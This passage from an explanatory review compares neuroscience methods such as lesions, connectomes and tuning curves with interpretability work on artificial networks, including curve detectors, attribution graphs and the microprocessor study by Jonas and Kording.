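Research on the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, gives an example of evidence for an area's role. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the colliculus made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak. For the weakest motion, the delay was about five times what slower eye movements could explain. This fits the idea that the colliculus helps end a decision once there is enough evidence, because without that help the monkey would need more evidence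 to stop. Silencing LIP produces a bias without this pattern, so the two areas probably have different roles even though both affect the same choices.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) describes a task that separates the time of a decision from its content. The monkey first looks at a neutral target to show that it has decided, and only later reports the direction. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP cells during the task. Recordings like these can suggest more precise roles for LIP, but testing those roles would still require an intervention. An experimenter could also wait until a monkey has compensated for the loss of LIP and then silence another area. If the bias returned, that area was probably helping to compensate.

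More generally, Hu's team say researchers should treat their choice of what to study, whether a cell, an area or a population, as a hypothesis. They should also check which parts of an explanation hold across tasks and systems, and revise that choice if necessary. Jeurissen's team found a bias that faded within sessions in two tasks, which suggests that a single area may be too small a unit for explaining these decisions.

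Artificial networks make all of these steps easier, and Shih's team carried out most of them on one example. They trained language models to track a simple system through a series of moves and write down its state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of one written bit without changing the text. If the model used this representation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

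It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for similar changes in random directions. When the researchers kept the altered state and changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. A push towards one fixed answer couldn't make the answer change with the move, so this is good evidence of a role as well as of use. A steering vector built for the first version produced the desired next state 64% of the time, but at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the record.

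Shih's team then looked for the connections that carried the altered bit to the next state. In the first version of the task, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four links together removed 69%. The record had the same role in both versions, but the model used quite different connections to read it.

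## Reading function from wiring diagrams and weights

Decoding and stimulation don't show how a cell comes to respond as it does. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell in V1 prefers a line at one angle because it sums signals from LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. To test this, researchers had to find directly connected LGN cells and simple cells and compare their receptive fields.

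### Testing the simple-cell wiring

In *Specificity of monosynaptic connections from thalamus to visual cortex* (1995), Reid and Alonso recorded from an LGN cell and a simple cell in cats at the same time. If the LGN cell directly excites the simple cell, its spikes make the simple cell more likely to spike within the next few milliseconds. On Hubel and Wiesel's account, an on-centre LGN cell should connect to a simple cell if its centre falls on a strip where light excites the simple cell, but not if it falls on an inhibitory strip. The connections mostly followed this rule.

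A year later, David Ferster and colleagues cooled cats' cortex until its cells almost stopped firing, so that simple cells received little except LGN signals. The remaining input was still strongest at nearly the same angles as before.

Such tests are slow because connected pairs are rare. In one set of mouse recordings, *Efficient mapping of the thalamocortical monosynaptic connectivity in vivo* found 23 connections among 82,588 pairs of LGN and V1 cells. Recording the LGN cells' axons inside the cortex raised the yield to 205 connections in 15,801 pairs.

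The evidence supports the row of inputs but doesn't show that the row alone produces a cell's preference for one angle. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* points out that LGN cells in every species studied so far already respond slightly better to some angles than to others, and proposes that inhibition in the cortex sharpens this bias. A simple cell's responses can't distinguish between the two explanations, because either arrangement would produce a preference for one angle.

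We also can't determine a cell's function from its connections alone. A cell that fires when at least one of two inputs is active can have the same wiring diagram as a cell that needs both, with only their thresholds differing.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers make one by cutting tissue into very thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each cell from slice to slice. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the largest attempt to combine such a map with recordings of neural activity. The MICrONS project imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse watching films, then used the same tissue to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another.

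Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to ask whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Software makes mistakes when it traces thin axons, so people corrected the axons of 148 excitatory neurons by hand. For each of these neurons, the researchers compared three groups of cells:

- cells that receive a synapse from it
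- cells whose dendrites (the branches that receive signals) come within 5 micrometres of its axon but get no synapse
- cells in the same region that its axon never approaches.

Connected cells had the most similar responses, near misses came next and the remaining cells last. Axons therefore tend to run near similar cells and, among the cells they pass, to form synapses with the more similar ones. If they simply connected to whatever they touched, the near misses would have been as similar as the connected cells. The pattern held within V1, within higher visual areas and in both directions between them.

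A digital twin let the researchers separate what a neuron responds to from where its receptive field lies. Similarity between cells in either property predicted which dendrites an axon would run beside, but only similarity in what the cells respond to predicted additional synapses.

The rule is real but weak. Larger synapses, which are usually stronger, tended to join more similar cells, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity explained about 0.1% of the variation in size. The data also come from one mouse and leave out inhibitory neurons. They contain 6,608 connected pairs onto roughly 3,900 receiving cells, an average of fewer than two known inputs per cell. That is too few to explain one cell's response from its inputs, as Hubel and Wiesel tried to do for the simple cell.

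To look for a function of the rule, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network with 1,000 recurrent units to classify images. Training strengthened connections between similar units, and cutting those connections reduced accuracy more than cutting random ones of the same strength. This makes it plausible that the rule helps the mouse see, though no one has cut the corresponding connections in an animal.

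The same map allowed a first test of Hubel and Wiesel's other proposal, that complex cells get their tolerance for changes in position by combining input from less tolerant cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* scores each neuron by how much the images that excite it can differ, on a scale where an ideal simple cell gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving cell scored 0.16 higher than the sending cell on average, compared with 0.14 for the near misses. The difference is in the direction Hubel and Wiesel predicted, but it is nearly as large between unconnected cells, and only 19 sending cells contributed to the result.

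### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

Researchers have got much further with the fruit fly, whose visual system has far fewer cells and a repeating layout. Two of its cell types, T4 and T5, respond to movement in one direction. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* recounts that early wiring maps showed different kinds of cell connecting to different positions along the dendrites of T4 and T5. This arrangement suggested several ways T4 and T5 could detect direction, which experimenters spent the next decade testing.

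Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons, belonging to 64 cell types. Units were connected only where the fly's neurons are. The strength of a connection was

weight = sign × strength of one synapse × number of synapses

The connectome gave the number of synapses in each connection, and measurements of gene activity showed whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The strength of a single synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for all connections between the same two cell types. They also assumed that cells of the same type shared a resting voltage and a reaction speed, both unknown. This left 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections. The researchers estimated these numbers by training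 the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

They trained 50 versions and compared their responses with published results from 26 studies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells moving dark ones. Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed:

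| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Preference for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on motion | Good | Good |
| Full wiring and random values for the unknowns | Good | Poor |
| Training on motion, but only a list of which cell types connect | Poor | Poor |

The light and dark preferences are the less impressive result because they follow mostly from the wiring and the signs of the connections. Predicting the direction preferences also required training the model on a task, and the researchers could choose the right one because biologists had studied fly motion vision for decades. For an unfamiliar circuit, researchers would not know which task to use.

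The 50 models also show that the wiring doesn't fully determine what a cell responds to, since all of them had the same connections. In some, one subtype of T4 preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward and downward groups did almost equally well at the task. They differed because two of T4's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, had opposite preferences for light and dark in the two groups. A single recording from any of these cells would rule out the downward models.

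Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted what the fly's Dm3 cells respond to, though no one was known to have recorded from them. Each Tm1 cell responds to roughly one point in the fly's eye. Seung traced which Tm1 cells feed each Dm3 cell and found that they lie in a short row, at a different angle for each of three kinds of Dm3. By Hubel and Wiesel's reasoning, each kind should prefer lines at the angle of its row. *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), an undergraduate thesis, simulated the circuit and got tuning curves that closely resemble Heng Wu's recordings from Dm3 cells. In the simulation, the rows produced only part of the tuning and inhibition between cells produced the rest, much as critics of the 1962 model argue for cats.

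Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, ran the broadest check so far, recording from 91 types of visual cell in the fly. Wiring predicted preferred angles well but receptive field sizes surprisingly poorly. Currier (2025), in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, adds that summing a cell's inputs in proportion to their synapses describes its responses poorly, because a few strong inputs have an outsized influence. Cells with similar responses tended to have similar wiring, but the reverse did not reliably hold.

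### What a connectome leaves out

Lappalainen's team had to use training to find how strong synapses are and how quickly cells react. A connectome doesn't show reaction speed, and it indicates synapse strength only roughly, through the size and number of synapses. Their model also left out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how cells respond to their other inputs.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much these gaps can matter. Biologists published a map of the synapses between its 302 neurons in 1986, but the map helped little at first, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. In 2021, researchers who could finally identify each neuron in whole-brain recordings found no correlation between the wiring and which neurons were active together.

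Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton then stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, covering about two thirds of all possible pairs. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to respond to each other. But a model built from the connectome could not reproduce how signals spread, and stimulating a neuron often affected others it had no synapse with. Part of the reason seems to be neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant cells. In mutant worms that couldn't release them, responses were weaker in the pairs that seemed most likely to communicate this way.

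A later model from the same group did much better. The researchers restricted it to the worm's real connections and trained it on some of the recorded responses. It then predicted many of the others, including responses between neurons with no direct synapse, but it performed poorly with a scrambled map. This suggests that the wiring provides most of the information needed to predict responses, but only in combination with recordings. Four decades after the map, researchers can predict many of the worm's neural responses but still can't fully explain them. As the biologist Hannes Buelow told The Transmitter, "only the model knows" where the causes lie.

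### Curve detectors

Everything on this list is available for an artificial network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this among the main advantages of studying such networks, and also notes that everyone can study exactly the same one. For example, many researchers have worked on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs.

The best worked-out example is a group of InceptionV1 units that respond to curves. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI began in 2020 with the methods of visual neuroscience. They synthesised images that strongly activated each unit, and hand-sorted hundreds of photographs spanning a unit's full range of activation. They also drew artificial curves and plotted tuning curves for angle and radius. Each unit responded most strongly to curves facing a particular direction. When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's activation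 fell as the next one's rose, and together the units covered every angle.

Many of a curve detector's inputs come from units that detect short lines. Once the researchers knew which angle each of these units responds to most strongly, they could interpret the weights that connect them to the curve detector. The weights are positive for lines that run along the curve it detects at each position, and negative for lines that cut across it.

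A simplified arch detector, for example, scores the lines at three positions. On the left, it adds 1 for a rising line and subtracts 1 for a falling one. On the right, it does the opposite. In the middle, it adds 1 for a horizontal line. It then subtracts 1 from the total and sets negative results to zero.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising, +1 | Horizontal, +1 | Falling, +1 | 2 |
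| Straight line | Horizontal, 0 | Horizontal, +1 | Horizontal, 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | Falling, −1 | Horizontal, +1 | Rising, −1 | 0 |

This arrangement is a curved version of Hubel and Wiesel's row of inputs, although here the researchers could read every connection directly. The real circuit spans several layers and more than 50,000 weights, but its main idea can be described in a few sentences.

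In 2021 Cammarata's team tested that description by setting the weights of their own curve detectors by hand, without training. The resulting units had tuning similar to the originals. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the team then spliced these detectors into a model. A plausible explanation of a circuit can leave out something essential without anyone noticing, but a circuit built from that explanation would probably fail. No one has come close to doing this for a cortical cell. However, curves are an unusually easy case, because each detector is a single unit with a clear geometric purpose.

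### High-low frequency detectors

In 2021, Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors, a less obvious kind of unit than curve detectors, in InceptionV1 and several other image networks. These units respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Their weights match this description, since detectors of fine texture excite them on one side and detectors of coarse patterns on the other. They could help find the edge of an object, because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background.

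Something similar may exist in mouse V1. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started from the neurons rather than the artificial units. It used each neuron's digital twin to generate 20 images that excited the neuron strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. Many neurons responded strongly when one part of the receptive field contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any piece of a particular texture. When the researchers showed the mice new images built this way, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original 20, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole receptive field with texture.

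In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then gave the twins images in which an object and its background were filled with different stripes. Nearly all the model neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary, and differences in stripe spacing mattered more than differences in angle. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single set of stripes.

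The division of the receptive field is well supported, because the mice saw those images. The evidence for a preference for boundaries between fine and coarse stripes comes only from the twins. That is particularly worrying because the twins are convolutional networks, the same kind of system in which these detectors were first found. Even if the mouse cells respond to the same things as those detectors, we don't know whether the mechanism is similar, because nobody has traced the connections that produce this response in a mouse.

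### Why known weights are not enough

Language models are much harder to read than InceptionV1's curve detectors, even though their weights are just as accessible. One reason is superposition. In the earlier example, two units stored red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0). Suppose a later unit needs to respond to red, so its weights are also (1, 0). Green and blue then each reduce its input by half as much as red raises it. A reader can't tell from these weights whether the network uses green to suppress red or the suppression is a side effect of storing three colours in two units. If it is a side effect, it will hardly ever matter when the colours rarely appear together.

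Attention causes another problem. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is the same for every image. In a transformer, how strongly one word affects another depends on the attention between them, which the model computes afresh for each text:

effect of one position on another = attention × a fixed transformation of the first position's activity

The word "baseball" may strongly affect a network's representation of "bat" in one sentence and not at all in another. The weights determine both outcomes, but a diagram of them can't show which connections are in use for a given sentence.

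Scale is also a problem. Cammarata's team needed two long papers to describe one family of units, while a language model has billions of weights. A complete list of parts and connections, like a microprocessor's transistor diagram, can be accurate and still explain very little.

### Attribution graphs and sparse weights

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, deal with these problems by explaining one prompt at a time:

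1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, so that sparse features replace units that each respond to many things.
2. Run the prompt and hold the attention fixed at the values the model used. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.
3. Calculate each contribution by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of its connection. An activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
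4. Remove the features and links that barely affect the answer, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Change some of those features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

When Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to features for Texas, and linked those, together with features for "capital", to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards the answer. The graph also contained a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the answer did not depend on that step alone.

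The method leaves out a lot to produce such clear pictures. It holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas Cammarata's account of curve detectors applies to any image.

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

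One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One of its units detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. A person can follow the whole circuit. But the models were tiny by current standards and needed much more computation to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so the method doesn't yet explain the systems people use.

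In a 2026 survey that covers both approaches, Barez and colleagues still list scale and incompleteness among the open problems. A circuit may also apply to fewer cases than its description suggests. If a model handles two versions of a task through different connections, a correct diagram of the first could be a poor guide to the second.

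## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

Researchers can test a method by using it on a system they already understand. If it fails there, they have less reason to trust it on a brain or a language model, where they can't check its results against a known answer.

### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) ran such a check as a thought experiment. He studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but they seemed to him to understand the process less as the facts accumulated. So he imagined his colleagues trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred parts.

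They would buy a large supply of working radios and sort the parts by colour and shape. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which damage stopped the music. One laboratory would discover that a long metal rod is essential. Another would find that the radio plays without the rod but needs a certain graphite object. After a long dispute, somebody would find a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs, so each laboratory's lesion result would be correct for only one position of the switch.

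These biologists could fix a radio with a burnt part, because the damage would be visible. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since a badly tuned part looks normal and has the usual connections. Lazebnik blamed the diagrams biologists draw, which join named parts with arrows but give no quantities. An engineer's circuit diagram gives each part a value, so anyone trained to read it can calculate what the radio will do.

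The essay is a good satire, but nobody had removed anything from a radio. It couldn't show which methods would fail, or how badly.

### A chip with a known design

Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran the experiments in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the circuits of several of these chips and mapped all the connections between the 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The enthusiasts used this map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

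Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal. They simulated about ten seconds of each game without a player, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick.

Engineering students learn how such a processor works, so there was a clear standard for a satisfying explanation. The processor repeats a short cycle:

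1. It fetches the next instruction from memory.
2. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts it requires.
3. Those parts carry it out. For example, the arithmetic unit might add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each.
4. The result goes into a register or back to memory.

Each part has an explanation of its own. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The simplest adder takes two bits, *A* and *B*. Its "sum" output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and its "carry" output is 1 if both are:

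| *A* | *B* | Carry | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

To add longer numbers, the chip passes each carry to the next column, as people do on paper. Someone who knows this can predict the result of any addition and the effect of a fault. For instance, if the carry is stuck at 0 in an adder for two single bits, only 1 + 1 will come out wrong.

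### What each analysis found

Researchers had a complete wiring diagram of the chip, which they don't yet have for any mammal's brain. Jonas and Kording ran a clustering algorithm on the region around three registers to look for types of transistor, much as neuroscientists look for types of cell. One cluster contained transistors that hold a stored value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording were unimpressed, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the clusters don't explain how it computes. That seems a little harsh, since the clusters correspond to different jobs and an engineer could use them as a starting point.

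For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Lesioning any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while lesioning any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Of the remaining 385 or so, roughly 200 stopped two games and the rest stopped only one.

No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call the last group "*Donkey Kong* transistors" and so on. Suppose a fault holds one adder's carry at 0, and only *Donkey Kong* happens to need 1 + 1 from that adder while it starts up. The fault will then stop only *Donkey Kong*. The lesion shows that this game needs the part, but reveals very little about what the part does.

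To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor turned on, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning. Some of their curves had a single peak and others were more complicated, like the curves neuroscientists publish. Yet none of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the picture did.

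They then looked for coordination among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But the number that switched on together varied in a way that independent transistors could not produce. Weak correlations add up in large groups. If *n* transistors each have variance *v* and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, then

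variance of the number active together = *nv* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 64 transistors and a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, the variance of their summed activity is 4.15 times what it would be if they were independent. Neurons also combine weak pairwise correlations with strong overall coordination, and neuroscientists often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. But the chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and produce nearly the same statistics, so the pattern is poor evidence for any particular kind of interaction.

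Electrodes in the brain also pick up local field potentials, slow voltage changes that pool the activity of many cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching within patches of the chip. Different patches had different rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. The strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists read that fall as a sign that the brain is close to a tipping point between order and disorder, but the chip showed a similar fall and is unlikely to be near such a point.

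Granger causality is a method for inferring which region influences which. It compares two predictions of a signal *Y*, one from *Y*'s own past and one from the past of both *Y* and another signal, *X*. If adding *X* improves the prediction, *X* is said to "Granger-cause" *Y*. The name is misleading because *X* can Granger-cause *Y* without influencing it. For example, if an unrecorded source sends the same random signal to *X* after one time step and to *Y* after two, the past of *X* predicts *Y* perfectly, although changing *X* would not affect *Y*.

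The method was tested on five patches of the chip. It correctly detected the decoder's effect on the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and the registers' effect on the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*.

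The last analysis used every transistor at once. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates the activity of each transistor *i* at time *t* as a weighted sum of a few shared signals, with no negative numbers allowed:

activity of *i* at *t* ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*h*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆*h*₆(*t*)

Jonas and Kording used six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers have names for. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third tracked whether the chip was reading from or writing to memory.

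These are important signals, and the method found them without anyone specifying them in advance. But the researchers could recognise them only because they had the list of 25. In a brain, they would have had six unlabelled time courses. Even with the labels, identifying a clock and a read-write signal doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

### Was the test fair?

The paper, famous as a demonstration that neuroscience's methods fail, mixes two kinds of failure. Granger causality gave some false answers. The lesions, tuning curves and factorization gave true but incomplete answers, which become false only if someone adds a conclusion about what a part is for. Jonas and Kording judged all the methods against the explanation in an engineering course, which no neuroscientist would expect from a single tuning experiment, and they had no way to score partial success.

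Critics also object that games make bad experiments, because starting a game uses nearly every part of the processor and so can't separate one function from another. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would be more informative if they could control exactly which code the chip was running. But they reply that neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one isolated operation either, and that many now prefer to study natural behaviour.

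That reply is only partly convincing, because a well-chosen comparison task can help, as the stationary stripes did in Newsome and Paré's lesion experiment. The corresponding experiment on the chip would use two short programs, one that only adds numbers and one that only copies them. Transistors whose removal breaks the first program but not the second would mostly belong to the adder or its controls. Jonas and Kording mention custom programs as possible future work.

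Jonas and Kording also used no hypotheses. They applied each standard analysis to the chip once and never used one result to design the next experiment, whereas Hubel and Wiesel changed their stimuli whenever a cell surprised them. Jonas and Kording call what they tested the "naïve use" of these methods, and say that the most obvious help would have been better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. But they worry that there are so many possible theories of the brain that guessing may never arrive at the right one.

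The remaining objection is that a chip is nothing like a brain. A small team designed the chip, it learned nothing, and it has so little redundancy that damaging a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases. Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, has no noise, and lets researchers run any experiment.

This is true of measurement, but one difference made the search for function harder. Everything specific to *Donkey Kong* was in the game's program, which sits in memory, and the processor just carries out the program's instructions, so there was no reason to expect a transistor specific to the game. Training, by contrast, changes an image network's weights to suit its task, so a unit specific to dogs is at least possible. Language models are an intermediate case, because a prompt acts partly like a program. Someone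 who tested GPT-2's name mover heads only on sentences about Mary might wrongly conclude that the heads were specific to that name.

### Levels of explanation

To say what was missing from their results, Jonas and Kording turned to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who argued in the 1970s that an information-processing system needs explaining at several levels. Researchers should know what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, adapt this scheme to artificial networks and insert a level for the basic operations from which the procedure is built. Their example is a language model that completes "The capital of France is". The chip's adder fits the same scheme:

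| Level | Adding on the chip | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Return the sum of two numbers | Given "France" and "capital", return "Paris" |
| Algorithm | Add each column and carry | Score the attributes of France and of capitals, then pick the highest total |
| Basic operations | One-bit sums and carries | A memory that detects a pattern and returns what goes with it |
| Implementation | Transistors wired as gates | Feed-forward or attention layers |

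In the fact-recall algorithm, "France" might add 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 1 to "Paris" and "Rome". The totals are 3 for "Paris", 2 for "euro" and 1 for "Rome", so the model answers "Paris".

Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop once they have found a component that affects the behaviour, which is an incomplete account at the bottom level. They cite work by Hase and colleagues on facts that seemed to be stored in the middle layers of a GPT model. Researchers could not reliably use a fact's location to decide where to edit the model to change that fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have led to a better prediction of where to edit. The chip's lesion map is incomplete in the same way, because it lists the parts each game needs but not the procedure that uses them.

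They propose using each level to constrain the others. They would use an algorithm to decide which operations to look for in the layers, and reject algorithms that the layers could not run. They doubt that researchers can start from the parts and work upwards without a theory, since even choosing which parts to record involves assumptions.

The scheme helps researchers notice what an explanation lacks, but it is less useful for telling whether the explanation is true, because anyone can fill in all four rows with a plausible story. To check whether it is true, Vilas and colleagues recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if the mechanism it proposes were absent. Researchers can only find out whether a method provides such a test by trying it on systems whose design they know.

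### Advantages the chip study did not use

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, and urges colleagues to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". The simulated chip offered a version of all six:

| Advantage | On the chip | What Jonas and Kording did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every unit on any number of inputs | Every transistor, running any program | Recorded every transistor, but only for the first seconds of three games |
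| Knowing every connection and its strength | A complete wiring diagram and a known rule for each transistor | Ran the simulation and clustered one region, but traced no gates |
| Repeated parts, which leave fewer to study | Circuits that repeat for each of the eight bits in a byte | Saw the repeats in the wiring, but did not use them to simplify the chip |
| Searching for the input that activates a part most | A search for instructions that switch a transistor on | Did not try it |
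| Removing, forcing or editing any part | Any change to any set of transistors | Forced single transistors on |
| Letting everyone study the same system | A simulator that anyone can run | Built on other people's reconstruction |

Some of the unused advantages would have helped a lot. The 6502's instruction codes are one byte long, so there are only 256 of them. An experimenter could run each one with many inputs and record which transistors become active. Transistors that are active during addition but not during loading or storing would help locate the adder.

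Repetition matters even more in a convolutional network, where units at different positions share weights. Olah therefore counts only about 1,000 different units in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for people to look at them all.

So good access alone does not produce understanding. Cammarata's team had the same kind of access to InceptionV1, but used it to test a hypothesis about curve detectors. Jonas and Kording mention the standard that someone understands a part when they can describe it well enough to replace it, and the team's hand-built replacements also meet that standard.

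Neuroscience's methods may also work better on networks than on a chip. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note on his website, Olah writes that he used to think networks resembled brains only superficially, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. His latest example was a set of units in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, that resemble the Halle Berry cell. This is weak evidence, since people notice matches more readily than mismatches, but the chip study has no comparable cases.

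### Artificial networks as test systems

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees with Jonas and Kording that neuroscientists should test their tools on a system they can fully observe, but prefers artificial networks to a chip. These networks have units that are more like neurons than transistors are, and they learn tasks that animals also perform. The test is fair as long as the networks satisfy the assumptions built into the tool, even if they don't work like a brain.

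Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage. Researchers who know the right answer may convince themselves that a method led them to it. The chip's clock signal illustrates the danger, because the factorization produced an unlabelled time course and the researchers supplied the name. In a trained network, an experiment has to take the place of the answer sheet. Lindsay grades each tool by how far it gets:

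1. It gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives an intuition that is too vague to act on.
3. It gives a specific idea that suggests a new experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the idea.

Most of the results from the chip would earn the second or third grade, since Jonas and Kording did not follow them up.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. Suppose an analysis separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the type of noise. If that description is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand and to report every outcome, because analyses that reveal nothing rarely reach journals.

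This is only a plan for trials, and it can't cover everything neuroscientists do. For example, most artificial networks have no noise or rhythms, so they are poorly suited to testing the analysis of local field potentials.

Researchers often judge a model of the brain by how well it predicts recorded neural activity. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this method by substituting a known network for the brain and checking whether the comparisons could identify its architecture. Success varied considerably and depended on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of images. Similarity scores also had limited use for identifying broader features of a network's design. A high score on a benchmark like Brain-Score is therefore weak evidence that the brain is built like the high-scoring network.

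Interpretability researchers have built networks with known circuits. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into the weights of a transformer. Anyone who analyses the transformer can check their conclusions against the program. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, though, so a method could pass this test and still fail on an ordinary model.

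InterpBench, released by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, contains transformers that are each trained to use a circuit chosen in advance. The training penalises any influence from parts outside that circuit. Because the weights are learned, they are more realistic, and the correct circuit is still known, at least for small tasks.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests methods on models closer to the ones people use. One test measures how well a method finds where a model represents a particular variable. A method that learns from examples of that variable did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. The true circuit is unknown for most of the models in MIB, so a second test mainly scores how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and several different circuits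 can do that equally well.

### Controls with nothing to find

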